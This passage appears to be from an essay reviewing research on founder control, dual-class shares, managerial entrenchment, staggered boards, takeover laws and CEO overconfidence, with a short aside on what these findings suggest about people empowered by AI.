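The evidence that founders take more as they age is less direct. Among companies with weak sales, older dual-class companies adjusted their investment less to their prospects than older one-vote companies did, as one would expect if founders were reluctant to shrink what they had built. In 114 companies where both classes of share traded, the premium buyers paid for votes was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter than in the youngest. That premium is a common but doubtful measure of private benefits. Adams and Ferreira cite a theoretical paper by Levit himself, with Malenko and Maug, in which the premium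 can be zero or negative even when insiders and outsiders have a real conflict.

Studies disagree about whether companies gain value when they give up their dual-class shares. Cremers and colleagues found that Q rose by 0.14 on average in the year a company moved to one vote per share, and they report that Lauterbach and Pajuste (2015) found similar gains in Europe. But when Kim and colleagues compared 224 such companies with others that stayed dual-class, Q fell at first and took several years to recover. Part of the difference is that the 0.14 is a before-and-after change with no comparison group. The effect also depends on the company's age. When the change was announced, shares of companies listed for more than 12 years did 5.2 points better than those of younger ones, which fits a model in which older companies gain from ending founder control and younger ones lose.

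Controllers also choose when to give up their votes. They are most likely to do so when control has become worth little to them, or when giving it up would raise the company's value a lot. The gains from these voluntary changes are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a rule forced every controller to give up their votes.

### Did control cause the difference?

When investors compete to buy into an exciting company, its founder can insist on extra votes. In that case the high value explains the votes, and the later decline may only be excitement wearing off. Cremers and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude this. But they found that sales of the paired companies grew at nearly the same rate in the three years after listing, by 41.9 per cent a year for the dual-class companies and 39.9 per cent for the others. So the dual-class companies had no visibly better prospects, although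 investors may have thought they did. Excitement alone would also not explain why value fell most where the wedge widened.

Companies leave the sample when they fail or a buyer takes them over. Fewer than half of the dual-class companies in the table remained by the eighth year. If the worst founders had bankrupted their companies by then, the survivors would make founder control look better than it was. Takeovers can distort the comparison the other way. A badly run one-vote company may attract a buyer and drop out, while a badly run dual-class company stays because its founder refuses to sell. The remaining one-vote companies would then look better on average as they aged. Some of that difference would be a real cost of keeping bidders out, but it would not mean that the founders had got worse. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, adjusted for the different rates at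 which companies disappear and still found that dual-class companies lost value faster as they aged.

The study of companies that switched gets closer to a causal answer, but a founder may know things that past data do not show. For example, a founder with a promising invention in the laboratory has good reason to secure control before telling investors about it. His company's Q and patents would then rise after the switch even if control contributed nothing, and the trends before the switch would still look parallel.

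Kim and colleagues tried to get around such problems by comparing companies on different stock exchanges. Until 1986, the New York Stock Exchange did not allow dual-class shares, while two rival exchanges did. Many companies wanted protection during the takeover wave of the early 1980s, but those listed in New York could not get it this way. Companies that adopted dual-class shares on the other exchanges gained about 0.28 in Q relative to similar companies in New York. This is reassuring, but it rests on only 22 adoptions. The adopters also still chose dual-class shares, and some of the New York companies in the comparison might not have wanted them.

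The authors also argue from their model that if founders' choices alone explained the pattern, dual-class founders would put in less effort and divert less from the company. The evidence suggests they do more of both. This argument depends on the model and its proxies being sound. The studies make a strong case that the premium fades as companies age, and a reasonable but unproven case that control causes both the premium and its disappearance.

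### Founders, heirs and start-ups

Founders may add value for reasons unrelated to their votes. Fahlenbrach (2009) studied large American companies and found that those still led by their founder invested more in research and in plant and equipment. Their shares also beat the market by a wide margin through the 1990s and early 2000s, which suggests investors had underrated founders. But the study covered founders who still ran their companies, whether or not they had extra votes. It also left out most founders who did badly, because they usually lose the job long before their companies become large.

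Villalonga and Amit (2006) compared founders with their descendants in the Fortune 500. Family ownership was associated with higher company value when the founder was chief executive, or was chairman with a hired chief executive. Companies run by a descendant were worth less. If bad conduct occurs because competition for power selects for people prone to it, heirs should behave better, since they did not compete. The lower values do not settle whether they do, because an honest heir may be a worse manager. Villalonga and Amit also found that dual-class shares and similar devices reduced the founder's premium.

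The findings of Cremers and colleagues seem to contradict this last result. They defined a founder-manager as a founder who was still chairman, chief executive or another senior executive at listing. At the end of the listing year, having a founder-manager made almost no difference to Q among one-vote companies, but dual-class companies with a founder-manager had a Q about 0.7 higher than one-vote companies without one. The two results are compatible if extra votes help a young company and hurt a mature one. Fortune 500 companies are mostly old and very large, and the premium that Cremers and colleagues found had gone within about seven years.

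The founder's age also mattered. Only dual-class companies whose founder-manager was 49 or younger at listing had a clear premium, about 0.57 of Q over the first six years. These companies then lost more than they had gained, and their fall was over three times that of companies with older founders. The younger founders had not become more secure in their posts or acquired larger wedges than the older ones, so neither explains the steeper fall. Investors may have overrated the younger founders at first, or these founders may have been better at starting companies than at running large ones. Hendricks and Howell (2021) likewise found that founder-led companies have a premium at listing that fades as they mature.

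The evidence from private start-ups is less favourable to founders. Wasserman (2017) found that American start-ups whose founders still controlled the board or held the chief executive's job had markedly lower valuations than those whose founders had given up control. He calls this a dilemma, because founders often have to give up control to get the money and skilled people that make a company valuable. The cause could also run the other way, since a founder whose company attracts little outside money has no investors pressing him to give up control. Either way, founders who take their companies public without giving up control are exceptions to this pattern, and they may be unusually able or lucky.

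### Protecting a vision, and for how long

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend founder control by arguing that a founder may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet judge. The two sides can disagree without either being selfish or foolish. A founder whom investors can dismiss has to follow their judgement, but control lets him carry out his own plan. If he is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes. On this view, much of what critics call a private benefit of control is the freedom to pursue a plan for everyone's profit.

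The patent results and the premium for young founders fit this argument. The premium at listing is harder to explain, because investors who pay extra for a founder's plan can apparently see some value in it already. If they couldn't, the shares should start cheap and beat the market later, but Gompers and colleagues found no reliable difference between the returns on dual-class shares and those of the market from 1995 to 2002. Goshen and Hamdani could reply that investors may believe in founders in general but expect to lose their nerve in a bad year, and so pay more for a company that doesn't leave the decision to them.

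Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) accept that a founder's control may benefit the company at first, but argue that the benefits fade and the costs grow. The founder carries out his original plan, and the company then needs other skills. He also sells shares, so he has less to lose from bad decisions. Bebchuk and Kastiel predict that he will not give up control when it stops being useful to the company. If moving to one vote per share would add $1 billion to the company's value, a founder with a fifth of the equity would gain $200 million but lose control, so he would refuse if control were worth more than that to him.

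The life-cycle results fit this. Only 18 per cent of the dual-class companies in the listing study moved to one vote per share within nine years. The yearly conversion rate peaked between the fourth and sixth years and then declined, just as the average premium was turning into a discount.

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause under which the other shareholders would vote, after a set number of years, on whether to keep the extra votes. Cremers and colleagues think the evidence supports this if the vote comes no earlier than the seventh year. Kim and Michaely also favoured it in 2019. They found that 66.2 per cent of dual-class companies already had a sunset, but most of these took effect only if insiders transferred their shares or their combined stake fell below a threshold. Only 6.4 per cent had a time limit, such as the seven years that the review site Yelp set when it listed in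 2012.

They were more doubtful in their 2026 paper with Levit. The earlier version reported that innovation slowed more in ageing dual-class companies than in others, but the new one reports that it rose faster. One likely reason is that the standard patent database disproportionately omits dual-class companies, a gap the 2026 paper fills from another source.

In their revised model, a founder who knows his control will end puts in less effort from the start. The 2026 paper's evidence is that companies with sunset clauses did not change in value when they moved to one vote per share, while companies without the clauses lost value when they did the same. The authors infer that sunset clauses had already weakened the founders' incentives. But investors can read the deadline in the charter and would have priced it in long before it arrived, which would produce the same result. It is therefore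 plausible, but not established, that sunset clauses reduce founders' effort.

A sunset clause triggered by a fall in the founder's equity may fit the evidence better than one triggered by a date, because value fell most where the gap between the founder's votes and his equity widened. Kim and Michaely called equity-based clauses ineffective, since insiders decide whether to trigger them. But a founder can avoid triggering one only by keeping more of his own money in the company, which gives him a reason to run it well. The threshold would have to apply to the founder alone, since other insiders sell too. The clause also wouldn't protect against a founder who keeps a large stake and is sincerely wrong.

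### What a share price leaves out

In most dual-class companies, the founder's high-vote shares never trade, so researchers have to assume a price for them. Cremers and colleagues use the price of the ordinary shares, and Kim and colleagues usually add 5 per cent. Neither price includes what control is worth to the founder. Q therefore mostly reflects how outside investors fare, and a company that is worth less to them could still be worth more to its founder.

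Q also leaves out harm to people who own no shares, unless the company has to pay for it. Suppose a practice saves a company $10 million but costs its customers $50 million, and there is a one in ten chance that a court will make the company repay them in full. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the practice raises the company's value by $5 million, even though customers and shareholders together lose $40 million. Investors might pay more for shares in a company whose founder did this and less if the founder refused.

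A discount on a founder-controlled company could therefore mean that the founder is wasting money or that he is refusing to make money in ways that harm people. Media companies made up a large part of the dual-class sample in the 1990s. A newspaper family that uses its votes to protect reporters from budget cuts lowers the value of the shares, and so does a family that uses its votes to run a loss-making campaign for a politician it likes, so Tobin's Q cannot distinguish between them. None of these studies measured the effects on readers, customers, staff or the public.

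## Are companies run worse when their executives are hard to remove?

Most chief executives of large companies are hired managers with too few shares to win a shareholder vote, but some are very hard to remove because company rules, state law or a compliant board protect them. They also lose almost none of their own money when they waste the company's. If being hard to remove makes people run companies worse, the effect should be at least as visible among these executives as among founders.

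### Counting the rules that protect managers

*Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) introduced a measure that much of the later research either uses or criticizes. The economists gave about 1,500 large American companies, excluding those with dual-class shares, one point for each rule that strengthened managers against shareholders. The 24 rules included staggered boards, poison pills, state takeover laws, limits on shareholders' right to call a meeting, and golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover). Two of the rules, secret ballots and cumulative voting (which lets minority shareholders concentrate their votes on one director), help shareholders, so a company scored a point for lacking each one. The economists weighted every rule equally and made no judgement about which ones did harm.

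They likened a company to a republic, in which voters elect representatives who leave most decisions to officials. They put companies with 5 points or fewer in a "democracy" portfolio and those with 14 or more in a "dictatorship" portfolio. In 1990 the democracies included IBM and Wal-Mart, and the dictatorships included Time Warner and Kmart. "Dictatorship" is an exaggeration, since shareholders in these companies could still replace the managers if they had enough time and money.

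| | Democracies | Dictatorships |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in 1990 | 158 | 85 |
| Share belonging to the S&P 500 index | 15% | 49% |
| Average Tobin's Q in 1990 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Value at the end of 1999 of $1 invested in September 1990 | $7.07 | $3.39 |
| Return per year | 23.3% | 14.0% |

Part of this gap reflects the kinds of shares in each portfolio. After allowing for company size, recent price trends and similar factors, Gompers and colleagues estimated the gap at 8.5 per cent a year. About three-fifths of that came from the dictatorships doing worse than expected, and the rest from the democracies doing better. The gap fell to about 5.6 per cent when they compared each company with others in its industry. When they also gave small companies the same weight as large ones, it fell to 3.6 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

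Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), then narrowed the 24 rules to the six that mattered. Four of these limit the power of a majority of shareholders: staggered boards, limits on changing the bylaws, and requirements for more than a simple majority to approve a merger or to amend the charter. The other two are poison pills and golden parachutes. The more of the six a company had, the less it was worth, and companies with many of them also had poor returns between 1990 and 2003. The list became known as the entrenchment index, and researchers had used it in more than 300 studies by May 2015, according to Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the entrenchment index* (2015).

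### A gap in returns that closed

A badly run company should have a low share price, but its shares aren't necessarily a bad investment. Suppose one company earns $10 million a year and a worse-run rival earns $8 million. If investors know this, they pay a fifth less for the rival, and a buyer of either earns the same return. The gap in returns during the 1990s therefore suggests that investors had underestimated the difference in performance between the two kinds of company.

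If so, the gap in returns should have closed once investors noticed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, extended the calculation to 2008 and found that it had. In the 1990s the democracies beat the dictatorships by 0.69 per cent a month on the longer index and by 1.23 per cent on the shorter one. From 2000 to 2008 neither gap was distinguishable from zero. They also found that, until the end of 2001, companies with few protective rules tended to surprise investors and analysts more pleasantly with their profit announcements than companies with many did, but that this stopped from 2002.

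The timing fits this explanation only roughly. Press coverage of corporate governance jumped in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but the break in returns came, on average, in November 2000. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang respond that learning is gradual and that academic interest had been rising since 1998. The break also came during the fall in technology shares, but their results held when they left out "new economy" companies.

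Companies with many protective rules continued to be worth less and to perform worse throughout the period. Gompers and colleagues had offered three explanations for the pattern they found:

- The rules let managers waste money.
- Managers who foresaw trouble had adopted the rules to protect their own jobs.
- The rules happened to go with some other trait that hurt performance.

"Corporate Governance and Equity Prices" (2003) tested three explanations for why companies with more rules protecting executives from removal had lower stock returns in the 1990s. The first was that the rules led to worse management. The paper found some support for this, since companies with more rules spent more on plant and equipment and bought more companies. The second was that executives had foreseen poor performance and adopted the rules to protect their jobs, and the paper found no support for it. The third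 was that the companies differed in other ways that affected returns, and observable differences explained up to a third of the gap. The paper could not establish whether the rules caused the lower returns, because companies had chosen most of the rules themselves.

### Laws that most companies had not asked for

The state takeover laws of the 1980s offered a way around this problem. Most companies had no part in passing them, and a law could suddenly make the same executive harder to remove. A typical law stopped a hostile bidder from merging with its target for several years unless the target's directors had approved.

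Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when takeovers are less of a threat. States might pass such laws when their economies are in trouble, and a slump would then look like an effect of the law. But a takeover law covers companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories are. Two factories in Ohio can belong to companies incorporated in different states, only one of which has passed a law. A slump in Ohio affects both, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the law.

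After the laws passed, wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar staff. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Managers who wanted to build empires should have opened more plants once they were harder to remove. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers instead prefer a quiet life, avoiding hard bargaining over pay, the unpleasantness of closing plants, and the work and risk of opening them.

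Of the three explanations for bad conduct by people in power, this result best fits removal of restraint, because most of the managers were already in office when the laws took effect. The result also shows that studies of share prices give an incomplete picture, since staff who got raises and workers whose plants stayed open gained when managers were under less pressure.

Lawyers have long doubted that anti-takeover laws made much difference. By the late 1980s, the Delaware courts had largely accepted that a board could use a poison pill to refuse a bid, and a board can adopt one in days. A company without a pill therefore has a "shadow pill", meaning one it could adopt if a bid arrived. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy and Firm Value* (2026) makes the related point that studies of adopted pills alone may miss much of the effect. The same objection applies to governance indices, which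 give a point only to companies that already have a pill.

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, describe the problems with treating the laws as an experiment. The protection a law adds depends on the state's other takeover laws, the defences a company already has and recent court decisions. Another problem is that large companies had urged some states to act, as Gompers and colleagues note. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined nine earlier studies and found that many results depended on leaving this context out, but they did not accept the lawyers' stronger claim that the laws added nothing.

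Baker (2025) comes closer to accepting it in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*. He re-ran the standard analysis with newer statistical methods and found little evidence that state antitakeover laws had a consistent effect on what companies did. The older methods can go wrong because states passed their laws in different years, so researchers partly compare newly protected companies with companies that were already protected.

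Suppose one state passes a law in 1986 and another in 1989, and the law leaves each company's productivity one point lower in its first year, two points lower in its second, and so on. Between 1986–88 and 1989–91, average productivity falls by two points in the later state and by three in the earlier one, where the losses are still growing. Using the earlier state as the benchmark would therefore suggest that the law raised productivity by a point in the later state, although it lowered productivity in both. In his summary of the work, *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, Baker uses a method devised by the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna that avoids such comparisons.

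Baker's result is a serious problem for the quiet-life finding. Bertrand and Mullainathan compare factories in the same place, which accounts for local slumps but doesn't by itself remove the problem of comparing states that passed the laws early with states that passed them late. Still, Baker casts doubt on whether the laws made managers' jobs more secure. If the shadow pill had already made their jobs secure, the laws added little protection, and a study of the laws cannot show how managers behave once they gain it.

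### Proposals that barely passed

Shareholders at American companies often vote on proposals to remove a protection for executives, such as a staggered board. Companies where these proposals pass easily probably differ in many ways from those where they fail badly, but a company where one wins 50.5 per cent of the vote should be much like a company where one wins 49.5 per cent. *The Vote is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2010) compared companies on either side of such close votes and found that the two groups were similar beforehand.

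In the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, companies where a proposal narrowly passed gained 1.3 per cent on the day of the vote relative to those where one narrowly failed. Most of these votes are advisory, and boards sometimes ignore them, so a pass only makes the change more likely. Allowing for this, Cuñat and colleagues estimate that adopting a proposal adds 2.8 per cent to a company's value. *The vote is cast*, the published version of their study, reports a larger gain at companies with more takeover defences. Companies that repealed such defences later invested less and made fewer acquisitions, according to *The Effect of Corporate Governance on Shareholder Value* (2011), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

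This is probably the best evidence that protecting managers harms shareholders, but the method assumes that neither side can influence a close result. Managers may be able to, because without a secret ballot they can see how particular shareholders are voting, and in the 1990s fewer than one in eight large companies had one. The price rise may also include more than the value of the rule itself. A board that loses a vote learns that its shareholders are willing to organise, so investors may expect it to behave better in general. Proposals only come close to passing where many shareholders are already unhappy, so the 2.8 per cent may not apply to companies whose investors are content.

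### The dispute over staggered boards

About 60 per cent of the large companies in the Gompers sample had staggered boards, which prevent shareholders from replacing most of the directors at a single annual meeting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2017) describes two camps. One relies on research by Bebchuk and Cohen and holds that staggered boards lower company value by protecting bad managers. The other, which includes Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, argues that a board that can't be replaced quickly can get a higher price from a bidder and invest for the long term without interruption.

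The two camps were partly making different comparisons. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2014), in *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, confirmed that companies with staggered boards tend to be worth less than those without. But when they followed the same companies over time, they found that value rose after a company adopted a staggered board and fell after it gave one up. Their explanation was that companies tended to adopt staggered boards when their value was already low.

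The published version, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017), makes a more modest claim. It found no sign that staggered boards lower company value, and linked them to higher value only at innovative companies and at those that depend heavily on relationships with staff, suppliers or customers. A supplier may hesitate to spend years building equipment that only one customer can use if a new owner could soon cancel the contract. A board that is hard to replace makes the company's promises more credible. Kim and colleagues' model of founders rests on the similar idea that a founder who expects to stay has more reason to put in effort that is useful only inside his own company.

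*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers and Sepe, 2016) urged the firms that advise shareholders on voting to reconsider their blanket opposition to staggered boards. *What Matters in Governance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) extended the criticism to the entrenchment index, arguing that studies based on it had encouraged people to equate good governance with strong shareholder rights.

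*Settling the Staggered Board* repeats the work of Cremers, Litov and Sepe, and the same method at first gave similar results. But the method compares each company with its own average, so it assumes that any trait the researchers did not measure stayed constant from 1991 to 2013, which is unlikely over such a long period. When the researchers split the sample into two shorter periods, staggered boards had no significant effect on company value. Fewer companies changed their boards within each shorter period, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

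On average, staggered boards seem to do little measurable harm, while the close votes suggest that removing a defence adds a few per cent to a company's value. Both can be true if protection matters mainly at companies whose shareholders already want a change. Protection makes little difference to a good manager, but a bad one might lose his job without it, so his shareholders have more reason to try to remove it.

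### Quiet life or empire

The evidence is mixed on what protected managers do with their freedom. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that they built fewer plants and closed fewer. Other results look more like empire-building. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found more capital spending and more acquisitions where managers had more protection, and Cuñat and colleagues found that both fell after companies removed a takeover defence. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang also cite research in which companies with worse scores on governance indices made acquisitions that investors disliked and got less value from their cash. However, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's study of dual-class companies found that insiders with many votes invested too little.

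These studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A manager who dislikes conflict could still make too many acquisitions, because buying a company gives him more to run without forcing him to shut a factory or confront his own staff. Or managers may differ, with some preferring a quiet life and others expanding, and the average would then depend on which companies a study covers. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right.

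Protected managers paid their staff more, kept old factories open or overpaid for acquisitions, and their companies lost a few per cent of their value or some productivity. None of this looks much like the behaviour of a reckless ruler. These averages can hide a few executives who did far worse, but weak checks on a hired manager often seem to lead to complacency, and many of these managers had enough freedom to do something dramatic but did not.

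Whether this is reassuring about people empowered by AI depends on why the managers were passive. A manager who leaves an old factory alone avoids months of negotiation and a real risk of failing in public. If managers are passive mainly because acting is tiring and unpleasant, a person whose AI systems do the planning and negotiating would have less reason to be passive. AI would change less if managers are passive because they already have what they want. Studies of factories and share prices cannot separate these motives. Hired managers are also a poor guide to people who seek power to carry out a grand project, since a hired manager can be content with a comfortable job.

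## What does overconfidence in an executive do to a company?

An overconfident executive overrates his own judgement or his company's prospects, so he can choose a plan that is bad for shareholders because he thinks it is good. The controller in the private-benefit formula knows that the plan is bad for them but chooses it because he enjoys it. An overconfident executive need not be greedy or selfish, so overconfidence could also explain how a decent person misuses power.

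### Measuring it from outside

*Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) describes a ten-year survey in which American finance chiefs gave ranges that were meant to contain the stock market's return 80 per cent of the time. The actual return fell within their ranges only 36 per cent of the time.

Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives by looking at how they handled their own money. They introduced the method in 2005 and refined it in *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007; journal version 2008). A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day he receives the option. It typically lasts ten years, and he can use it after about four. An ordinary investor has good reason to hold an option, because the price may rise further and he can spread his risk elsewhere. A chief executive is not allowed to sell the option or bet against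 his company's shares, and his job and much of his wealth already depend on the company. Once the option is well in profit, a cautious executive should cash it in and diversify.

Suppose an executive holds 100,000 options to buy shares at $100, and after nine years the shares trade at $140. He can take a gain of $4 million now or wait for the final year. If the shares fall by 20 per cent to $112, his gain shrinks by 70 per cent to $1.2 million, and if they rise by 20 per cent to $168, it grows by 70 per cent to $6.8 million. A fall would also make his job less secure and reduce the value of his other shares. He will wait only if he strongly expects a rise or doesn't mind the risk.

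Malmendier and Tate classified a chief executive as overconfident if he ever held an option into its last year when the shares stood at least 40 per cent above the price at which the option let him buy them. They took this threshold from a model of a cautious executive with two-thirds of his wealth in company shares. The exact threshold matters little, because the typical option in this group was 253 per cent in profit at the start of its last year.

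An executive might have other reasons to wait, so Malmendier and Tate tested several of them against data on 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994.

| Other reason to hold an option | What should follow | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| He has good inside information | Holding should earn more than cashing in early and buying a stock-market index | On average it earned no more |
| He wants to signal faith in his plans | Investors should welcome his acquisitions | They reacted worse than to other executives' acquisitions |
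| He wants to postpone income tax | He has no reason to buy more companies | He bought more |
| He likes risk | He has no reason to favour cash payment or buying into unrelated industries | He tended to do both |
| He never gets round to it | He should leave his other investments alone too | Over 68 per cent had made other trades in the previous two years |

The inside-information test is less decisive than it looks, because the difference between the two groups it compares could have been chance. Executives who lost by holding their options were clearly more likely to make acquisitions, while the result for those who gained was too uncertain to show whether they were too.

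As a further check, Malmendier and Tate searched five business publications for articles that called an executive "confident" or "optimistic", or instead "cautious", "steady" or something similar. They counted only articles from before his first acquisition, since a big deal might change how journalists described him. Executives whom the press had mostly called confident had 1.8 times the odds of making a first acquisition in any given year. Their paper *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?* (2005) also linked press descriptions to investment decisions. But the correlation between the press measure and the option measure was only 0.1, so the two mostly pick out different people.

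*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) uses a consulting firm's reports on four-hour interviews with candidates for senior jobs, 67 of whom became heads of listed companies. The nine who held their options too long had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and general ability. Most of the interviews took place before the candidates got the job, so being in office did not by itself create these traits. Nine people is a very small group, but the results suggest that the option measure captures lower ability as well as overconfidence.

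### Spending when there is money to spend

An overconfident executive doesn't always invest too much, because he overrates his existing company as well as his new projects. If investors value the company less than he does, he thinks new shares would sell for less than they're worth, so he may pass up projects that would require issuing them.

Suppose a company is worth $880 million and could spend $100 million on a project worth $120 million. To raise the money, it sells new shares that make up 10 per cent of the enlarged company, which is worth $1 billion. The old shareholders keep $900 million, a gain of $20 million, so the company should go ahead. But its overconfident chief executive thinks the existing business is worth $1.3 billion and the project $140 million. He calculates that the old shareholders would keep 90 per cent of $1.44 billion, or $1.296 billion, and lose $4 million, so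 he turns down a good project. If the company already had a spare $100 million, he might spend it on a project worth $90 million that he valued at $105 million.

Investment at companies with overconfident heads should therefore follow the supply of cash more closely. Malmendier and Tate found this in their 2005 work, and their 2015 review repeated the test on data from 1996 to 2012. The effect was modest, in that when cash flow rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), investment rose by 8 per cent of a standard deviation more under overconfident executives than under others. The effect appeared among companies without a good credit rating but not among those that could borrow cheaply. It also lost statistical significance when Malmendier and Tate measured cash flow and investment in the same year, as many earlier studies had done.

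Malmendier and Tate also studied the jump in borrowing costs in August 2007, which came before the recession and which no single company caused. Among companies with at least 30 per cent of their long-term debt due in 2008, those with overconfident chief executives cut investment more sharply than the others, by over half a standard deviation. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but only about 30 companies had that much debt due.

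### Hubris and acquisitions

The economist Richard Roll proposed in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986) that overconfidence alone could explain why companies buy each other. Suppose a company is worth $100 million to any owner and trades at that price. Five executives estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. Their average is right, but only the last two will bid above the market price, so whoever wins pays too much, a problem known as the winner's curse. A careful bidder would allow for this and usually stay out, but an overconfident one trusts his own estimate over the market price and bids anyway. In the simplest version of Roll's account, the target's shareholders gain what the buyer's shareholders lose.

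Shareholders tend to lose when their company buys another. Malmendier and Tate cite an estimate that American buyers lost over $220 billion in market value when they announced bids between 1980 and 2001. Executives who knowingly built empires could equally have caused those losses, so the total alone doesn't show that overconfidence was responsible. But executives who held their options too long made at least one acquisition in 16 per cent of their years in the sample, against 11 per cent for the others, and their odds of making one were 65 per cent higher. The pattern also held when one executive succeeded another at the same company. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option to its last year and bought no companies in the four years the data cover. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some to the end and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

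Investors liked these executives' deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 per cent if its head was overconfident and 0.12 per cent otherwise. Adjusting for the method of payment, the size of the board and similar factors widened the gap to about 1.1 percentage points. Overconfident executives accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that buyers' shareholders lost on announcements in the sample, although they were in charge in only about a sixth of the company-years. A few very large deals may account for much of that total. Share-price reactions also reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

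In *Explaining the Premiums Paid for Large Acquisitions* (1997), the management scholars Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick found that buyers paid more above the market price when their own company had recently done well, when the press had recently praised the chief executive, and when he earned far more than the next most senior officer. They treated these circumstances as signs of hubris. The link was stronger where he also chaired the board or where many directors were company insiders. The buyers' shareholders also lost more where the signs of hubris were stronger, which counts against the explanation that successful executives paid more because they had better plans for the target.

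### Narcissism

An overconfident executive can be modest and merely wrong about his prospects, whereas a narcissistic one has an inflated view of himself and constantly needs admiration. In *It's All about Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Hambrick studied chief executives in the computer industry. They inferred narcissism from the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, his prominence in press releases, his use of "I" rather than "we" in interviews, and the gap between his pay and that of the second-highest earner. Executives who scored higher changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' results swung further in both directions but were no better or worse on average.

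Each of these measures can reflect something other than narcissism. A designer or a publicity department may choose the photograph, and a company with a famous founder may feature him because it sells products. How often an executive uses "I" depends partly on the interviewer's questions. The pay gap is the biggest problem, because a board that cannot refuse its chief executive may overpay him whatever his personality. An executive with such a board can also buy more companies, so researchers who use the pay gap could mistake the effects of power for those of narcissism. Combining several indicators helps only if they don't share the same fault, but a dominant executive can probably get both a large photograph and a large salary.

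### More patents for the same money

Overconfident executives also have a better record on innovation. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that between 1993 and 2003 companies with overconfident heads obtained more patents, and more citations to them, for a given amount of research spending. In the 2010 version, they report that the advantage existed only in innovative industries. Companies with overconfident heads had more volatile share prices, but their sales, return on assets and Tobin's Q were no lower.

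The way researchers identified overconfident executives weakens this result somewhat. Before 2006 the standard database on executive pay didn't list individual options, so Malmendier and Tate note that studies using it had to estimate how far an executive's options were in profit on average. That average rises with the share price, so a company whose shares had soared on a promising invention could seem to have an overconfident chief executive unless the researchers adjusted fully for past returns. Hirshleifer and his co-authors also used press descriptions, which don't depend on options, although journalists may write more admiringly about inventive companies.

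In theory, some overconfidence should help. A chief executive with most of his wealth in one company is likely to refuse risky projects that shareholders with many investments would welcome, and overconfidence offsets his caution. Goel and Thakor's *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* presents a model in which overconfidence raises a company's value up to a point and lowers it beyond that. Overconfident executives in the model also spend too little on finding out whether they are right. Even a board that acts purely for shareholders is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a realistic one, so managers can rise through overconfidence without being ruthless. The board then dismisses executives at both extremes of confidence. Consistent with this, a 2011 study by Campbell and colleagues, cited in Malmendier and Tate's review, found that boards were less likely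 to force out moderately optimistic executives than very optimistic or very pessimistic ones.

### Whether anyone can restrain him

Directors with different information and no stake in the executive's project might catch a sincere mistake. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on accounts and auditing, and the stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) uses these changes to test whether independent boards help. Its 2014 draft, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, reports that after the changes, overconfident executives invested less, took less risk, paid higher dividends and made better acquisitions, and that their companies performed better and were worth more.

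The new rules are a more likely cause of the improvement than the crash in technology shares shortly before them. Losses in the crash might have humbled these executives, since *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?* (2011) found that overconfident executives made better acquisitions after losing money on their own share trades. But Banerjee and his co-authors did not find that improvement at companies that already met the new standards, whose executives had lived through the same crash.

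Accounting research described by the Wisconsin School of Business found that overconfident executives kept managing their reported earnings after 2002, for example by adjusting discretionary spending, so at least part of the improvement in performance did not add lasting value. This weakens the evidence for lower risk and better acquisitions less than the evidence for better performance.

*Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?* (Kolasinski and Li, 2013), the published version of the 2011 paper, found that strong, independent boards helped overconfident executives avoid bad acquisitions. Researchers quoted in the Strategic Management Society's *Overconfident CEOs are more apt to pursue breakthrough innovations* think that a powerful board can make such an executive adjust a failing project, but that one without expertise in the business can make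 matters worse. *Why female board representation matters* found that male chief executives held fewer options deep in profit where women sat on the board, and that these companies invested less aggressively. It is hard to tell whether the women changed the executives' minds or whether companies that appoint women also choose less confident men.

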